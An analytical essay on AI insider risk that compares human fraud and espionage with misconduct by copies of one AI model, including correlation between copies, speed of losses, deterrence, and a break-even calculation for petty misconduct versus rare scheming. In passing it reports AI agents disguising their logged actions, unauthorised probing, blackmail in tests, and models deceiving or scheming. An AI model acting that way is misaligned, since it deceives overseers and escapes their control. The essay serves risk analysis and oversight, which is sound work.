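If 100,000 employees each have an independent 5% chance of cheating, the expected number of cheats is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 69. A correlation of just 0.01 leaves the expected number unchanged but raises the standard deviation to about 2,180. As the number of agents grows, the standard deviation shrinks towards zero as a share of the mean if they are independent, but never falls below about 44% of the mean if they have this correlation. Nagaraj and Lee similarly find that adding agents cannot dilute the worst losses from a shared model.

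Correlation between acts of petty misconduct doesn't change their expected total harm if each act does the same harm regardless of the others. But it makes the bad years much worse, as it did when sales quotas encouraged misconduct across Wells Fargo.

#### How alike are the copies?

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often two subjects give the same answer when asked to name something such as a city, a colour or a disease. They asked 301 people and 16 language models 12 such questions, and collected 50 separate answers to each question from each model. Some subjects could give any valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to differ from it.

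| Task | Two people agree | Two copies of one model agree | Two different models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies agreed about four times as often as people when there was no reason to agree. They were also worse than people at giving different answers when that was the goal. The second row is relevant to collusion because the copies gave the same answer nearly three-quarters of the time without being able to communicate.

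But copies of a model did not always give the same answer. When any answer would do, agreement ranged from 27% for a small DeepSeek model to 92% for one of Google's Gemma models. Naming a colour is also very different from deciding whether to deceive someone. Most runs of Mythos 5 in AISI's tests included no unsanctioned actions, so copies of a model can behave differently even in similar circumstances. A shared disposition may lead to misconduct only when a copy has the right opportunity.

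Buying models from several companies may reduce the correlation less than one would hope. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulated financial markets where two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weak models from the same company. The result may not hold outside trading, and the paper's prediction that the shared risk persists as the number of agents grows still needs testing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Overlapping training data and similar training methods could explain this, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). That paper still rates the risk highest when all the agents use the same base model.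 Sharing a base model may become normal because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes, few companies can afford to build a leading model.

Agents can also influence each other. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents defer to one another more under stress, they tend to go wrong together even when they run on different models. The Hugging Face breach may have involved both mechanisms, since the agents had similar training and a message board.

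Even so, a thousand copies with the same disposition will not automatically conspire with each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that coordination between copies may be unreliable and that the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can do, because useful work also depends on local information, tools and permissions. OpenAI's agents sometimes disrupted each other's work during the Hugging Face attack.

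### Fast offenders with long logs

Large human frauds usually take months or years, which gives employers time to catch them. For a steady fraud,

loss = (loss per hour) × (hours until someone stops it)

The median executive fraud in ACFE's 2026 survey cost $475,000 over 23 months, or about $28 an hour counting nights and weekends. An AI agent that did damage 1,000 times as fast would reach the same total in 17 hours. A quarterly audit would come far too late to prevent that loss, and even a daily review might come too late.

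Many known insiders also worked for years before their first recorded offence. But if a model acquires a harmful disposition in training, it already has that disposition when it is first deployed.

However, an AI agent can leave a record of nearly everything it does, while an employer sees only a small part of what an employee does and none of what the employee thinks. The record's value depends on whether anyone reads it in time. Société Générale and OpenAI both missed chances to act on alerts. Some of the Hugging Face agents also disguised their recorded actions.

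Developers often replace a model within months, which could cut short the kind of long-running deception that made Hanssen so damaging. But the deception would continue if the next model had the same disposition, or if the old one had left instructions where its successor would find them.

### Deterrence and dismissal

Clark and Hollinger's survey suggests that fear of getting caught restrains many employees. They can lose their income, reputation and freedom. It is unclear whether anything comparable restrains a model. Martin and Mercer suggest deterring outsiders who might plant or manipulate an AI insider, but do not propose a way to deter the AI itself. They are also unsure whether an AI system can be accountable in any meaningful sense.

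A threat could even provoke misconduct, as it did in the blackmail experiments. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a later version of the same paper, calls one such test contrived because it gave the model a survival-like objective and no ethical option.

Training is perhaps the nearest thing to punishment for an AI, since it can make a behaviour less likely in future. But it can also make a behaviour more likely, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced some of its agents' unauthorised probing.

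Dismissal also works differently, because a dismissed thief is replaced by a different person, who is probably more honest, while an AI agent that is shut down and replaced with another agent is still the same model. Wells Fargo had a similar problem, because the replacements it hired faced the same sales quotas.

However, a developer can withdraw a model and stop all the copies it controls at once, whereas no employer can remove every person of a given type. Withdrawing the model also stops its honest work, so an organisation that depends on it for most of its operations may delay doing so, much as employers in ACFE's survey dismissed fraudulent executives less often than fraudulent employees.

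Past misconduct could be more informative about a model than about a person, whose record often omits earlier offences. Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as AISI could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems. Each entry would be relevant to every copy of the model involved, at least until the developer changed the model.

### How large a loss can get

An embezzler can't steal more than the employer owns or can borrow, which roughly caps the employer's loss. Harm to other people can exceed that cap even with human insiders, as it did in the savings and loan fraud and the Hanssen case.

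With AI, the maximum loss could be much higher. If thousands of firms use the same model, a single flaw can harm all of them, so the assets of any one firm no longer limit the total. Some of the harm may also be irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a bank's capital is useful because money can replace lost money, but that there is no equivalent reserve for irreversible harm. Most AI systems can still act on the physical world only through other equipment, such as infrastructure controls, but Martin and Mercer think this limit is weakening quickly as robots and drones improve.

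Records of human insiders are therefore a reasonable guide to losses that a human in the same post could also cause, but not to the size of a loss that spreads through thousands of firms in a day.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that AI systems perform n tasks a year. A fraction p of the tasks involve petty misconduct, which costs c each time. A rare event, such as a successful attack by a coherent schemer, would cost L and has a probability q of happening in any one year. The expected losses are equal when npc = qL, which gives

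q = npc / L

If AI systems perform 100 million tasks a year and commit petty misconduct in 1 of every 10,000, at $50 each time, the 10,000 petty acts cost $500,000 a year. A rare act that causes a $1bn loss costs more on average than all the petty misconduct combined if its annual probability is above the break-even point of 1 in 2,000.

| Petty rate | Annual petty loss | Break-even if L = $100m | Break-even if L = $1bn | Break-even if L = $100bn |
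|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50m | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5m | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |

The answer changes by a factor of a million between the top left and bottom right of the table, and none of its values is absurd. The cost per act matters just as much. OpenAI reported deception in about 2% of GPT-5's reasoning responses, which would put petty misconduct above the top row. But if each deception cost only 25 cents, 100 million responses would again cause an annual loss of $500,000.

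L should be the mean loss from the rare events. Using the loss from a typical event instead would make the break-even probability too high.

#### Whose loss?

A company with assets of $200m can bear only the first $200m of a $1bn loss. Customers, creditors or the public would bear the other $800m. If the company bears all $500,000 of the petty losses, its break-even probability for the rare loss is 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 2,000 for society as a whole. When the true probability lies between these figures, petty misconduct costs the company more on average, although the rare event costs society more. The company would then have a financial reason to spend its safety budget on petty misconduct, even though that is the smaller problem for society.

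That comparison uses only averages. A company that can easily absorb a $500,000 loss every year might not survive the rare event even once, so its managers could reasonably give that event more weight than the formula does.

#### Where the inputs come from

Developers can count n, and they can estimate p by auditing a random sample of tasks. Human data help little in estimating p, because a nurse who takes bandages home and a model that falsely claims to have run a test have almost nothing in common except that both acts are small. Human data can help estimate c when the misconduct causes an ordinary loss, such as money paid out on a false refund, but the loss from a false report depends on what someone does after believing it.

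Human data are most useful for estimating L, the size of the loss. The Barings and Société Générale cases show how much one person with a trader's access can lose, and an AI agent with the same access could presumably lose as much.

They cannot supply q. To see why, split it in two:

q = (chance that the model is a coherent schemer) × (chance that such a model succeeds within a year)

If a scheming model had a 5% chance of success in a year, the break-even of 1 in 2,000 would correspond to a 1% chance that the model is a schemer. Human cases may give a rough idea of a schemer's chance of success, because they show how often well-placed people get past weak controls. They can't show how likely a model is to be a schemer, which depends on how developers train it. Redwood Research very tentatively puts the probability of deceptive alignment, its term for models that scheme, at 25%, and that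 of human spies at 80%. Both estimates cover the whole period before AI makes human workers obsolete, so neither is an annual probability for a particular model.

Direct testing cannot fill the gap either. At the break-even point, the catastrophic act happens once in 200 billion tasks. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need to observe 600 billion tasks without such an act to rule out a higher rate, which would take 6,000 years at 100 million tasks a year. Tests that create opportunities for misconduct need far fewer trials, but they don't show how often real opportunities arise.

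Engineers sometimes set a target for a risk instead of estimating it. Barrett and colleagues' safety case requires the chance of unacceptable harm from scheming to stay below 1 in 40,000 over three months, or about 1 in 10,000 a year. Unacceptable harm includes any loss above $10m and any death. A $10m loss with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year would cost $1,000 a year on average. Petty misconduct that occurred in 1 in 10,000 tasks and cost $50 each time would cost as much over 200,000 tasks. So a company that met the target but handled more tasks than that each year could still lose more to petty misconduct, unless its rare losses were far above $10m. But the target does not measure the actual risk, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the safety case does not derive the overall figure behind it.

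### What heavy human tails imply about scheming

The human evidence gives some support to concentrating on rare, coherent scheming. In fraud surveys, bank records and espionage files, a few cases account for a large part of the harm. Access seems to explain much of this, and organisations are giving AI systems more of it. The example of the two firms with 1,000 posts also shows why a clean record is little comfort. A firm that fills every post with one model would almost always see nothing wrong, and in many of those cases the disaster would just not have happened yet. On this reading, a developer that waits for schemers to appear in its loss data before taking them seriously will probably wait too long.

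The objection is that a heavy tail describes the size of losses once they occur, but doesn't give the probability that a model will scheme at all. Human insiders act because of debts, grievances, causes or greed, and investigators have found enough such insiders to know that most large workforces include some. Nobody has a comparable count of coherent schemers among AI models. Applying the executives' share of fraud losses to scheming AI would mean assuming, without evidence, that schemers are about as common among models as fraudsters are among executives.

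Heavy-tailed losses are not specific to deception either. Internal fraud accounted for only 6% of the losses in the main Basel comparison, and the most costly AI incidents that users posted on X mostly looked like mistakes. One agent deleting the wrong database could cause the $1bn loss in the calculation, and so could thousands of copies taking the same careless shortcut on the same day. A $1bn loss from any cause would therefore be more likely than one from scheming, perhaps much more likely, and human data cannot show how much of that probability comes from scheming.
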